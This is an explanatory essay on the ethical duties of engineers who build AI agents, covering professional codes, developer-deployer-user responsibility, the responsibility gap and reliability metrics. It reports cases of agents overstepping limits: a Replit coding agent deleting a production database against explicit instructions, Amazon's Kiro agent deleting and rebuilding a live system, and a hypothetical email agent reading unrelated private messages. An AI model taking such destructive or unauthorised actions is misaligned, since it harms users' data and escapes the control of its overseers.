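# The ethical responsibilities of engineers who build AI agents

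## What do the builders of AI agents owe, and who says so?

An AI agent is an artificial-intelligence system that pursues a goal over several steps, using tools and taking actions with limited human supervision. Companies already use agents to write software, serve customers and process office work. Professional codes of ethics and more recent guidance about agents support four duties for their builders. Builders should state honestly what an agent can and cannot do. They should look for its failures before anyone outside the team can use it. They should admit that nobody can predict some kinds of misuse. They should also press for safeguards, such as a spending limit or an approval step, before the agent is released.

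No code lists these four duties together. A reader has to assemble them from clauses that engineering and computing societies mostly wrote with other technologies in mind. Those clauses support some of the duties much better than others.

### What makes a system an agent

In *We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents*, Gabriel, Keeling and colleagues (2025) give the example of a user who types "get me a better mobile phone contract". A chatbot would only give advice, and the user would do the rest. An agent would fetch offers from a price-comparison site, choose one, authorise the switch, cancel the old contract and arrange payment of the cancellation fee from the user's bank account. If the agent chose badly, the user would have a contract to get out of, whereas they could simply ignore bad advice from a chatbot.

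Experts have not settled on one definition of an AI agent, and agents differ from other software by degree. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, proposes four scales: how hard and varied the system's goals are, how complex its surroundings are, how well it copes with the unexpected, and how much it can do without a person watching. A customer-service program that follows fixed rules scores low on the third scale because it cannot handle unusual requests.

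Most current agents combine a language model with written instructions, a memory, and tools that let the model's output change something, for instance by editing a file or making a payment. According to the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), two design choices determine much of the risk. The first is the range of actions that the tools and permissions allow. An agent that can only read a customer database can do less damage than one that can also write to it. The second is autonomy, the agent's freedom to choose its own steps. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue that autonomy is a deliberate decision by developers and does not follow from ability. They describe five levels, named for the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. A very capable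 agent can have low autonomy if its developers require it to consult the user before every action. If they are right, builders cannot blame an agent's unsupervised actions on advances in technology, because someone chose its level of autonomy.

Several kinds of people count as builders of AI agents. Engineers at a model company train the language model. Others, often at a different firm, connect it to tools, write its standing instructions and design the screen on which a user approves or refuses an action. A hobbyist can do that second job alone by connecting a rented model to an email account and a calendar. Professional codes apply much more readily to some of these builders than to others.

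### The four duties in the codes

Three codes of ethics matter most. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) adopted its current code in June 2018 (ACM, 2018). IEEE, the international society of electrical and electronics engineers, has a much shorter one. The US National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) last revised its code in July 2019.

Honesty is the duty with the firmest basis. Under Principle 1.3 of the ACM Code, a computing professional owes the appropriate parties "full disclosure of all pertinent system capabilities, limitations, and potential problems". IEEE members agree to be "honest and realistic in stating claims or estimates based on available data". NSPE tells engineers to avoid statements that misrepresent a material fact or leave one out. The rule on omissions matters for agents because a true figure can mislead. Pallikala and Hariprasad (2026), in *EEFA*,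 imagine an email agent that completes 95% of its tasks on a standard test. Along the way, it may have opened private messages unrelated to the task or taken irreversible steps without asking. A builder who publishes only the 95% figure makes a true statement that leaves out this behavior.

Principle 2.5 of the ACM Code is the main text on the duty to search for failures. It calls for thorough evaluation of systems and their possible risks, and reserves the phrase "extraordinary care" for machine learning. Principle 1.2 adds that professionals should analyse emergent properties, meaning behaviour that appears only when the parts of a system work together. Neither principle specifies a method or how much testing is enough. The NSPE code has a weaker requirement that engineers must advise a client or employer when they believe a project will fail, which helps only if they have looked for possible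 failures.

The third duty, admitting that some misuse cannot be predicted, rests almost entirely on another sentence of Principle 2.5. If nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, its makers must reassess those risks frequently as the system evolves in use, or not deploy it. Good test results at launch cannot satisfy this obligation, because it lasts as long as people use the system. Where builders can instead foresee the misuse or cannot avoid the harm, "the best option may be to not implement the system" (Principle 2.9). The IEEE and NSPE codes contain nothing comparable.

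Principle 1.2 of the ACM Code requires professionals to report "any signs of system risks" that could lead to harm. If managers do not act on a reported risk, the professional may have to "blow the whistle". Under the same principle, professionals should assess the situation carefully before reporting, because capricious or misguided reports can themselves do harm. IEEE members commit to "disclose promptly factors that might endanger the public or the environment" and not to retaliate against people who report violations. The NSPE code gives the most exact rule for disagreements. An engineer whose judgment is overruled in circumstances that endanger life or property must notify the employer or client and "such other authority as may be appropriate".

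These clauses concern reporting a danger. None of the three societies has written down a duty to argue for a particular remedy, such as a rule that the agent must ask before it spends money, but one can fairly infer that duty from ACM's instruction to minimise harm.

### How public safety came first

All three codes now rank the public above the employer. Ethics statements from the early 1900s made little mention of public safety, according to a training course from PDHengineer, a continuing education provider. They dealt largely with fair wages, manipulative advertising and competition from non-engineers, and one code of the period made serving the client as a "faithful agent or trustee" the engineer's primary obligation. The present NSPE code still includes the faithful agent duty, but lists it fourth and public safety first.

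The reordering took decades. NSPE (2026) traces its code to a draft that the society may never have adopted, printed in the May 1935 issue of its magazine. In 1946 the society's board approved a short set of canons prepared by a joint committee of engineering bodies. A Board of Ethical Review followed in 1954 to interpret the rules through hypothetical cases, and a formal code followed in 1964.

The NSPE and IEEE codes became stricter about public safety over time. An older NSPE text, quoted in an Online Ethics Center case, required only "proper regard" for the safety, health and welfare of the public. Engineers overruled by a "nontechnical authority" had to point out the consequences clearly. A later version, on TU Delft's teaching page *NSPE Verdict*, requires engineers to hold public safety "paramount" and describes protecting the public as their "primary obligation". IEEE adopted "paramount"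 later still, since the code it approved in February 2006 committed members to decisions "consistent with" public safety (IEEE, 2006).

The latest NSPE wording is stricter than its predecessors because it applies even when the person who overrules the engineer is technical. But it is also looser, since it now applies only when life or property is in danger, while the version on the TU Delft page also covered the public's health and welfare. The older clause would clearly have covered an agent that leaked thousands of people's private messages. Under the present one, an engineer would have to rely on the general canon instead.

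Appeals to safety have also protected engineers' income, so a professional body's assurance that a rule protects the public is not proof that it does. NSPE's code once banned competitive bidding, and the society defended the ban before the US Supreme Court by arguing that price competition would lead engineers to cut corners. The Court rejected that defence in 1978, and NSPE deleted the ban.

### Developer, deployer and user

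Engineering codes bind individual people. NSPE explains in a note to its code that real persons perform professional services, whatever form their business takes. But a chain of companies usually builds an AI agent, and OpenAI's 2023 white paper was an early attempt to divide the responsibilities along that chain.

Shavit and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which a user who does not live in Japan tells an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late for a refund. Three parties could have prevented this. The paper's other example, an appointment-scheduling assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4, shows who they are in practice.

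| Role | What the party controls | In the scheduling assistant | How it could have prevented the flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The model, and so the system's broad abilities and behaviour | OpenAI | Train a more reliable model that keeps to the user's aims |
| System deployer | The system around the model: instructions, tools, interface | OpenAI and the app's developer, jointly | Block actions that lack explicit approval |
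| User | The start of the task and its goal | The customer | Refuse to delegate purchases to a system known to be unreliable |

The airline, too, could have required a human to confirm the purchase. When several parties could have prevented a harm, each can blame the others. Shavit and colleagues respond that at least one person or company should be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm, and that society should agree on baseline practices so that it can identify who failed to follow them. They propose seven: checking that the agent suits the task, limiting its actions and requiring approval for important ones, giving it cautious defaults, letting users see what it does, monitoring it automatically, making its actions traceable to someone, and keeping the power to stop it.

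The OpenAI paper offers its three roles (model developer, deployer and user) as a mental model that does not fix who is responsible. If a hospital uses a diagnostic agent, more responsibility may fall on the doctor who consults it; if a company sells the same agent to consumers as a personal diagnostic tool, more may fall on the company. The paper does not try to say how two firms that share a role should split its duties. It does make the deployer or the user responsible for checking whether an agent suits a task, and it acknowledges that a model developer could not guarantee a model's behaviour to either of them. As a model developer, OpenAI had a stake in that allocation.

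Later guidance has kept these roles and divided them further. IMDA published its framework in January 2026 and revised it in May after comments from more than 60 companies. The revision separates firms that provide a platform for agents from firms that build applications on it. It also addresses a question that Shavit and colleagues had left open, which is how to keep human approval from becoming a rubber stamp. IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers override the agent and how quickly they respond, since someone who approves everything within seconds is probably not checking the agent's work.

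Also in May, CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, issued joint guidance with the National Security Agency and counterparts in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It gives separate recommendations to developers, vendors and operators, according to the law firm Crowell's summary, *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance*. Its premise, in a line quoted by the software vendor TinyFish, is that organisations should "assume that agentic AI systems may behave unexpectedly" and put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency. ACM's Principle 2.5 treats unpredictability as a special case that requires extra work, while the six agencies consider it normal for agents, at least until testing methods mature.

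Professional societies have also responded, though they have not gone as far. AAAI, the main American association for AI research, has adapted the ACM Code for AI professionals. Britain's Institution of Civil Engineers overhauled its rules in April, partly because of AI (ICE, 2026).

### Gaps and conflicts

The newer guidance is mostly written for organisations. An engineer whose employer ignores it has to rely on the professional codes, where the hardest conflict is between disclosure and confidentiality. Anyone who builds agents can face this conflict in practice, because the evidence that an agent is unsafe is often internal test results that belong to the employer.

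Principle 1.7 of the ACM Code protects trade secrets, client data and research data, with an exception for evidence that someone has broken the law, an organisation's rules or the Code itself. Professionals may disclose that evidence only to appropriate authorities. Danger alone is not an exception. If an agent is lawful and complies with company policy but sometimes deletes customers' files, an engineer who wants to report it outside the company must argue that releasing the agent violates the Code, perhaps because managers knew of the risk and did nothing to reduce it. The engineer has to make that argument alone and may be wrong.

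NSPE's code resolves the conflict between confidentiality and safety more clearly, although its text looks worse at first. One clause, which contains no exceptions, bars engineers from disclosing an employer's confidential business or technical information without consent. Another permits disclosure that the law or the code authorises or requires. The Board of Ethical Review has decided in favour of safety. NSPE quotes its reasoning that public health and safety "must take precedence" because the code calls only that obligation "paramount". Even so, in a case about a hospital, NSPE advised that the engineer might have to exhaust the internal procedures before reporting to an outside authority. IEEE has no confidentiality clause, which avoids the conflict but leaves its members without advice on it.

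The codes are also vague about who should receive a report. "Appropriate parties" and "appropriate authority" are clear when a building is unsound, because cities have building inspectors. In a 2018 case, NSPE directed an engineer to local, state and federal officials once internal efforts had failed. None of the three codes identifies an equivalent office for an agent that runs on servers in one country and spends money in another.

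Another gap concerns harm that builders intend. Some agents have to cause it, such as a security agent that disables an attacker's machine. Principle 1.2 of the ACM Code requires those responsible to ensure that such harm is ethically justified, but does not require them to justify it to anyone outside the team. Principle 2.3 demands more of professionals who intend to break an unethical rule, though that may matter less than causing harm. They should consider challenging the rule through existing channels first, and must accept responsibility for breaking it.

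Finally, the codes do not cover all builders equally. ACM addresses its Code to students, aspiring practitioners and "anyone who uses computing technology in an impactful way", which includes the hobbyist with the email agent. Only ACM members must commit to the Code, and the ACM ethics committee hears complaints under it. NSPE writes its code for licensed engineers, and few people who build software hold that licence. A hobbyist who belongs to no professional society can therefore release an agent to strangers without having agreed to follow either code.

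## Why should the duty fall on the engineers?

If every builder of AI agents has duties to strangers, those duties can't all come from a code of ethics, because some builders, such as hobbyists, never agreed to one. Philosophers and engineering ethicists have pointed to what builders know, what they can still change, the role they occupy, and how a release affects people who never asked for it. These arguments support somewhat different duties, and the argument from role fits AI developers rather badly.

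### Knowledge and control

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), most accounts of moral responsibility share three conditions: people are to blame for a harm only if they helped to cause it, could have known that it might follow, and were free to act differently. Before release, engineers usually meet these conditions better than anyone else. Suppose a team has seen its agent delete the wrong file in one test run out of fifty. No customer could learn that from a demonstration. The team can also still remove the agent's permission to delete files, while a customer who loses a file after release is too late to prevent the loss.

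This supports a duty to warn and a duty to repair, but not yet a duty to search for failures, since a team that never ran the fifty tests would have nothing to disclose. To support that duty, we must add that ignorance excuses only people who could not reasonably have found out. What people could have found out changes with experience. The encyclopedia describes a programmer who released a "computer worm", a program that copies itself, and saw it spread much faster than expected. Worms were so new at the time that it was fair to ask whether the programmer had been negligent, but nobody would accept ignorance as an excuse today.

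Builders of agents, too, are losing the excuse that they could not foresee the harm. In *The accountability vacuum*, Medsker and Virmani (2026) describe how a Replit coding agent wiped a live database holding records of more than 1,200 executives in 2025, although its user had explicitly told it not to touch production data. Builders can now foresee that a written instruction alone may not stop an agent from deleting data.

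The argument from knowledge weakens when agents write the software. *(No) Separation of Concerns* (Cheong, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reviews 33 philosophy papers on AI agents and draws out their implications for software teams. An agent that adds a feature also determines how long the feature keeps personal data and whether it works with a blind user's screen reader. If a developer approves the change without noticing these choices, perhaps nobody made them deliberately. The developer no longer has special knowledge of the product, but can still refuse approval. Cheong and colleagues advise teams to keep agent-written changes small enough to review, which would also restore some of that knowledge.

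### The role of an engineer

The philosopher Michael Davis bases the duty on membership in the profession. In *Thinking Like an Engineer* (1991), he treats a code of ethics as an agreement among engineers that benefits each of them. An engineer can refuse a dangerous shortcut more easily when other engineers would refuse it too. Anyone who accepts that benefit, and the trust that comes with the title, owes the other engineers the same conduct.

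Davis's main case is the space shuttle Challenger. On the night before the launch in January 1986, Robert Lund, vice-president for engineering at the rocket maker Morton Thiokol, recommended against it because of the cold. A superior told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund changed the recommendation, and seven astronauts died the next day. Davis argues that Lund could not set aside the engineer's role, because the others involved in the decision were relying on an engineer's judgment.

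It is unclear how many builders of AI agents hold such a role. Brent Mittelstadt, in *Principles Alone Cannot Guarantee Ethical AI* (2019), finds that AI development lacks four things medicine has: common aims and duties of loyalty to the people affected, a professional history with settled norms, proven methods for turning principles into practice, and strong mechanisms of accountability. Unlike a doctor, who can lose the right to practise for betraying a patient, a developer who ships a reckless agent can usually take another job.

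This objection seriously weakens Davis's argument, because fairness requires an engineer to keep an agreement only if enough others keep it. It does much less to weaken the arguments from knowledge and control, since someone who notices that a bridge is about to collapse ought to warn the next driver, whatever their occupation. Mittelstadt's comparison is better read as a reason to expect many developers to neglect their duties than as proof that they have none.

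### Release as an experiment

Mike Martin and Roland Schinzinger argued in their 1983 textbook *Ethics in Engineering* that engineering is a social experiment, because nobody fully knows what a new product will do until people use it. Experiments on people normally require informed consent. A post on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2016) compares the launch of the iPhone with that of a revolutionary cancer drug. The public would have insisted on a decade of trials for the drug, but nobody demanded anything similar for the phone, whose social effects were just as uncertain.

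Agents make the lack of consent more obvious. An agent that answers email affects everyone who writes to its owner, but only the owner accepted the terms of service.

Van de Poel (2015), in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, accepts the comparison with experiments but doubts that relying on informed consent would work. Developers often cannot identify everyone whom a technology will affect. Even if they could, any one of those people could veto the technology, however much it would benefit everyone else. The information a rational person would want before consenting may also not exist yet. Martin and Schinzinger had proposed that a representative group could consent on behalf of the rest, but van de Poel points out that they left it unclear whether the group must be unanimous. If a majority is enough, it is doubtful that the result still counts as informed consent.

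Van de Poel instead derives sixteen conditions from the principles of medical ethics. The table lists some of them and illustrates how each group might apply to an email agent.

| Principle | Some of the conditions | Possible meaning for an email agent |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding harm | Use other reasonable means of learning about the risks first; monitor; be able and willing to stop; scale up deliberately | Try it on dummy accounts, then on a few hundred users, with a working off switch |
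| Doing good | Expect some social benefit; distribute responsibilities clearly | Name the person who reads the logs and the person who may shut the agent down |
| Respecting autonomy | Inform people; obtain approval from democratically legitimate bodies; let people influence the experiment and withdraw | Tell recipients that an agent wrote the message, and let them reach a human instead |
| Justice | Protect vulnerable people; share hazards and benefits fairly; make harm reversible or compensate for it | Keep deleted messages recoverable and pay for losses |

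Van de Poel means these conditions as obligations that hold unless a stronger moral reason overrides them, and warns against using them as a checklist. Engineers can meet some of them, for example by building an off switch, but they cannot supply democratic approval. In van de Poel's account, engineers, companies, governments and perhaps society itself all take part in the experiment, whereas a clinic would have a single experimenter. This is why a clear distribution of responsibilities is one of the conditions. The comparison with experiments therefore gives a strong reason for safeguards but only a partial reason for making engineers responsible for them.

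When engineers release an agent, people bear unknown risks that someone else chose for them. One objection is that a release is not really an experiment. The *Editors' Overview* of a collection on experiments and new technologies reports Kroes's argument that "control", as scientists use the word, loses its standard meaning when the thing under study includes people and institutions. That may be right about the science, but the moral complaint does not depend on laboratory control. If anything, weaker control makes it more important that builders can stop the agent.

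### Many hands

When many people each contribute a little to a bad outcome, it can be hard to hold any of them responsible. Dennis Thompson named this the problem of many hands in a 1980 article about public officials, and Helen Nissenbaum applied it to computing in 1996. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, applies the analysis to machine learning. It restates four ways the problem arises in software: no one person in a company makes all the development decisions, separate groups write separate parts, the finished program depends on other programs, and the hardware it runs on can fail too. Machine learning adds another, because developers now reuse whole trained models that many people built.

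An invented case shows how this could happen with an agent. A software firm sells an agent that tidies customer lists, and three teams build it:

- The model team must make the agent choose the right command in at least 98% of test cases. It reaches 98.6%.
- The tools team must make the database carry out every valid command. One command, "merge", copies one record over another and erases the old contents.
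- The approvals team must make sure that a person confirms every "delete" command.

A shop assistant asks the agent to clear up duplicate entries in a customer list, which includes a father and son with the same name and address. The agent treats them as one person and merges their records, erasing the son's orders and warranties. No confirmation box appears because the agent never issues a "delete" command.

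All three teams met their specifications. The mistake falls within the 1.4% error rate that the model team reported, the merge worked as designed, and the approvals team covered every action labelled as a deletion. Cooper and colleagues describe how developers can use this kind of defence. If a skin-cancer classifier was right 94% of the time in tests, its developers can say that they expected each wrong diagnosis.

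But the people who wrote those specifications could have compared them. The tools team knew that a merge was irreversible. The approvals team could have asked for a list of all irreversible commands, and the model team could have told the others that its agent sometimes confused similar people. Either conversation would probably have exposed the danger. Involving many people makes it harder to assign blame afterwards, but it does not reduce what each team should have done beforehand, when preventing the harm would have taken an afternoon. The manager who divided the work also had a duty to make one person responsible for the agent as a whole.

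Cooper and colleagues also consider tracing harm through reused models a technical challenge that can be addressed. It is harder than in the invented case, though, where the three teams could presumably have met in one room.

### The responsibility gap

Suppose instead that the agent had picked up its merging habit from the shop's own data, months after the sale. Matthias (2004) argues in *The responsibility gap* that in such cases there may be nobody we can justly hold responsible. Matthias reasons that a manufacturer hands control of a machine to its operator through the manual, which sets out what the machine will do. The operator is then responsible for the consequences if the machine behaves as described, and the manufacturer is responsible if it doesn't. This arrangement fails when a machine keeps learning, because neither party can predict what it will do.

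In one of Matthias's examples, an adaptive lift learns the traffic patterns of an office tower. One day it leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the executive misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have foreseen that particular failure, and a system that learns by trial and error cannot avoid all errors. Matthias writes that as programming methods advance, the programmer changes from a "coder", who controls every line, to a "creator" of "software organisms".

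Matthias concedes in a footnote that the manufacturer might still be responsible for selling such lifts without properly advertising their dangers. Being unable to predict a particular act of a machine does not excuse the decision to release it. Matthias also argues that statistical knowledge does not help in assigning responsibility, because a good average does not rule out a particular error. But the decision to release a machine often depends on statistics. If the 1.4% error rate in the invented case held for merges, 10,000 merges would damage about 140 records. The builders could not predict which ones, but they would know enough to make merges reversible.

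Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) divide the responsibility gap into several gaps, rejecting both the view that it is unbridgeable and the view that it is a false problem. The two that matter most here concern culpability (who deserves blame after a harm) and active responsibility (whether the people who design and use a system recognise their duty to prevent harm). Matthias's argument is strongest on culpability, but engineers' duties before release belong almost entirely to active responsibility, and a team can carry them out without predicting everything its agent will do.

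Another proposal is to hold the agent itself accountable. Fisher (2025), in *Fictionalism about Agentic AI*, does not believe that an agent can truly be accountable, but suggests that people could treat it as accountable within an openly declared fiction. The fiction could also specify that the developer, deployer or user is responsible instead of the agent, and that version might be useful. Treating the agent as accountable has an obvious weakness, because Fisher has the developers write the fiction, and they have the most to gain if the agent takes the blame.

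### The nearest human

In practice, people tend to fill a responsibility gap by blaming whoever was closest to the machine. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, named this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator who had little control over the technology takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

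In the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, operators shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor. Newspapers blamed human error, but the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in a crucial tank, and the operators inferred it, wrongly, from another tank. In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, and the local police chief soon suggested that the company was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. Investigators later reported that Uber's software had failed to recognise the pedestrian, and that the car's own safety features were off while that software was driving.

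The operator does not always get the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave six patients massive overdoses, and the manufacturer took the blame. Elish suggests this was because investigators had worked for months before the story became public, and because the technicians had almost no way to know that the machine had malfunctioned. This comparison suggests that quick public judgments deserve particular suspicion.

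In the merged-records case, the shop assistant is the obvious crumple zone because they typed the request. An approval box would hardly have helped if it had shown only "Merge 212 records?" Medsker and Virmani argue that people can oversee an agent properly only if they know why it proposes an action and whether the action can be undone, have time to think, and have the technical power to stop it. Engineers decide whether the user gets any of these, which is a good reason to place the duty on them rather than on the person who clicks.

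Engineers can also become crumple zones, blamed for failures they had little power to prevent. In December 2025, according to Medsker and Virmani, Amazon's coding agent Kiro responded to a defect in a cost-reporting service by deleting and rebuilding the live system, which caused a 13-hour outage. Amazon attributed the outage to "user error" because an engineer's permissions had been too broad. Amazon required two people to approve such changes when human engineers made them, but it had not extended that rule to agents. Medsker and Virmani say that no human could have prevented the failure. That seems too strong, because extending the approval rule to agents could have prevented it, though that decision may well have been above the engineer's level.

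### Managers, modules and replacements

The Kiro case raises the most common complaint about engineers' duties, which is that managers hold the power. They set budgets and release dates and can overrule a worried engineer. Matthias also looks beyond the programmers, and told The Irish Times (2023) that closing the gap means tackling companies such as Google and Apple.

The complaint is right that an engineer whom managers overruled deserves less blame than the managers do, because freedom to act is one of the conditions of responsibility. But managers depend on engineers for information, and an engineer who keeps quiet about a failed test deprives them of the chance to decide well. Engineers therefore still have a duty to inform managers and argue their case, though they can fulfill it without winning the argument. This duty doesn't reduce the company's own, since two parties can each be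 fully obliged to prevent the same harm.

Responsibility is harder to assign when AI systems are built through a supply chain. For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the "AI Supply Chain"* (2023), David Gray Widder and Dawn Nafus interviewed 27 AI engineers in industry, open-source projects and universities. Many did not think they had the power, the ability or the responsibility to address the questions in ethics guidelines. They worked on modules and assumed that those questions were for someone earlier or later in the chain to address.

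Engineers are sometimes right to disown ethical questions about how their work is used, because a person who publishes a general-purpose model cannot inspect every agent that strangers build with it. Cooper and colleagues say that the maker of a component should state the limits of its appropriate use, and whoever builds it into a product should check that it suits the purpose. Each task requires knowing only about the next step in the chain. The interviews show that engineers disown these questions, but this is evidence about how companies organise their work and does not settle what duties the engineers have.

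An engineer might say, "If I refuse, someone else will build it." Bernard Williams gave the classic example in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973). George, an unemployed chemist with a family to support, is offered a job researching chemical and biological weapons. He opposes such weapons, but if he declines, the job will go to a rival who would pursue the research with more zeal. If only consequences matter, George should apparently accept. Williams thought this reasoning neglected the special responsibility each of us has for our own actions.

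Even someone who cares only about consequences has reason to question the premise that an engineer who refuses will simply be replaced. A replacement may take months to hire, may be less skilled, or may raise the same objection. Several refusals together can delay a project even when one would not. More importantly, replaceability bears on whether to take a job and hardly at all on how to do it. If the likely replacement would test less carefully, a scrupulous engineer has a reason to stay and test, but this does not justify keeping quiet.

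### Should anyone build fully autonomous agents?

All of this assumes that the agent is worth building. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue that the right safeguard for one class of agents is not to build them. They rank systems on five levels of autonomy, from a model whose output has no effect on how a program runs to one that creates and executes new code. They consider values such as safety, privacy and accuracy, and find that the risks to people grow as users cede control. Some benefits also grow, including efficiency and help for people with disabilities, but at the top level they find "no clear benefit" and many foreseeable harms. They prefer semi-autonomous agents, over which people keep some control.

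Their historical example is a false alarm in 1980, when American computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people checked other warning systems and found the error. This is a strong case for keeping a human in charge of irreversible acts, but it does much less to show that the limit should be set at writing code. An agent that writes programs inside a sealed test machine may be far safer than one restricted to a short, fixed list of commands, if one of those commands launches missiles.

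The definition is also unclear in borderline cases. Mitchell and colleagues describe full autonomy as writing and executing code "beyond predefined constraints", but their table of levels mentions only creating and executing new code. Many coding agents in everyday use would meet the table's looser description. Under the stricter one, a builder could comply by setting firm limits on where the code runs and what it can access, which is a much smaller demand than the paper's title suggests.

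Withholding a useful system can also do harm. Matthias describes a program that looks for lung cancer in biopsy images, intended for rural areas with no experienced pathologist. Its designers accepted more false alarms to make missed cancers very unlikely. Requiring an expert to check each result would defeat the program's purpose, and patients in those areas could die if it were withheld for being imperfect.

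Mitchell and colleagues could accept that example, since the program writes no code and takes no action of its own. They mention a broader objection, that fully autonomous general intelligence might help solve climate change and hunger, and reply that people should keep some control over any such system. The case against withholding is most convincing when its supporters can say who would go without help and why a safer version would not serve them. The patients in Matthias's example meet both conditions. The case is weaker for a shopper, who loses only a few seconds when an agent has to ask before spending money.

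## What does honesty about an agent's abilities require?

Whether a shopper should let an agent spend money without asking depends on how often it buys the wrong thing, and usually only the builder has tested that. Under the codes of ethics, builders should disclose limitations and not mislead by omission, but the codes don't specify which of many true figures to publish. The choice matters a great deal for agents because an agent can have much more capability than reliability, or the reverse. Capability is what an agent can do at least some of the time, and reliability is how consistently it does a task correctly over repeated attempts and under changed conditions.

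### Steps and attempts

Suppose an agent needs 50 steps to move a company's invoices to a new accounting system, and gets each step right 99% of the time. If success at one step doesn't change the odds at the others, its chance of finishing without a mistake is 0.99 to the 50th power, or about 61%. At 98% per step, the chance falls to 36%. To finish 95% of such jobs without a mistake, the agent would have to get about 99.9% of its steps right. A builder who advertises "99% accuracy" may be telling the truth about steps, but a customer could take this to mean that 1 job in 100 will contain a mistake, when the actual number is about 39.

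Counting repeated attempts can also make an agent look more reliable than it is. An agent that succeeds on 80% of attempts has a 99.8% chance of succeeding at least once in four tries (pass@4) but only a 41% chance of succeeding in all four (pass^4). Pass@4 suits a programmer who can run four attempts through an automatic check and keep one that works. It is the wrong figure for an agent that issues refunds, because each customer gets a single attempt and nobody discards the bad ones. A builder who published only pass@4 for a refund agent would deceive people, even though the figure is accurate.

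Mistakes are rarely completely independent. They often cluster, since an agent that opens the wrong customer's file may get the next ten steps wrong too. With the same 99% average, clustering leaves more than 61% of jobs free of mistakes. Agents can also notice and fix errors. But if the builder measured the 99% on short tests and the agent becomes less accurate as a long job goes on, 61% is too high.

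Repeated attempts at the same task are even less independent. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports that on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent using OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the agent succeeds half the time on the mixed tasks, its average success rate is 50%. Four independent attempts at that rate would produce at least one success on 94% of tasks. With the pattern METR observed, four attempts would produce at least one success on only about 65%, because the agent always fails at a third of the tasks.

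Very different agents can therefore have the same average. The table compares two invented agents, using a measure of consistency from Princeton researchers. For each task, the researchers double the success rate, subtract one and square the result, which gives 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails and 0 if it succeeds half the time. They then average over all tasks.

| | Succeeds 80% of the time on every task | Always succeeds on four tasks in five, never on the fifth |
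|---|---|---|
| Average success | 80% | 80% |
| At least one success in four attempts | 99.8% | 80% |
| Success in all four attempts | 41% | 80% |
| Outcome consistency (0 to 1) | 0.36 | 1 |

Most businesses would prefer the agent in the right-hand column, as long as they knew which tasks to keep away from it. A builder who has run each task several times can tell them which tasks those are, but they can't be identified from a single average.

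### Has reliability kept up?

The consistency measure comes from *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), which tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. It used two benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant that browses the web and handles files. In τ-bench, the agent acts as a customer-service worker who can issue refunds and change bookings.

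The researchers ran every task five times. They also reworded the instructions, changed the format of the data, made the agent's tools fail a fifth of the time, and asked the agent how confident it was in its result. From this they calculated twelve measures of consistency, robustness, predictability and safety.

Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose much more than reliability, which improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Agents handled broken tools well, but many did worse when a request was reworded, as when a customer asks to "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription". Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to solve a task and doesn't always use the same one. Newer models estimated their overall chance of success better than older ones did, but on GAIA some of the newest were worse at distinguishing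 their right answers from their wrong ones.

Rabanser and colleagues left safety out of their overall score because averaging can hide rare disasters. An agent that behaves well 99% of the time may do catastrophic damage in the remaining 1%. Reporting safety separately from overall performance is a good rule for builders' public claims too.

The study covers only two benchmarks, with one software set-up for each, and an AI model judged whether agents had broken safety rules. Stronger models have come out since. The study is good evidence that reliability did not rise automatically with accuracy over those two years, but much weaker evidence about any particular agent on sale today. Its most useful point for builders is that the reliability an agent needs depends on its autonomy. An assistant that is right 90% of the time can be valuable if a programmer reviews every suggestion, but it may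 be unfit for use if nobody reviews its work or can predict when it will be wrong.

### What a time horizon measures

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced METR's time horizon, the best-known measure of what agents can do. METR pays skilled professionals to complete tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. A model then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve that relates the model's success rate to the time the professionals took. The model's 50% time horizon is the human working time at which the curve predicts a 50% success rate.

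METR (2026) gives the curve as

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\ln h - \ln t)}}$$

where $p$ is the chance of success, $t$ is the time the task takes a human, $h$ is the 50% horizon, and $\beta$ determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Setting $p$ to 0.8 gives an 80% horizon of $h \times (1/4)^{1/\beta}$.

A time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can do, though it is easy to misread as the length of time the agent can work alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

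In March 2025 the best models had a 50% horizon of about an hour, meaning they could complete about half of the tasks that take a skilled person that long. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that by November 2026 public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. But the best of these models would still fail about half of the tasks that take a skilled person 27 hours.

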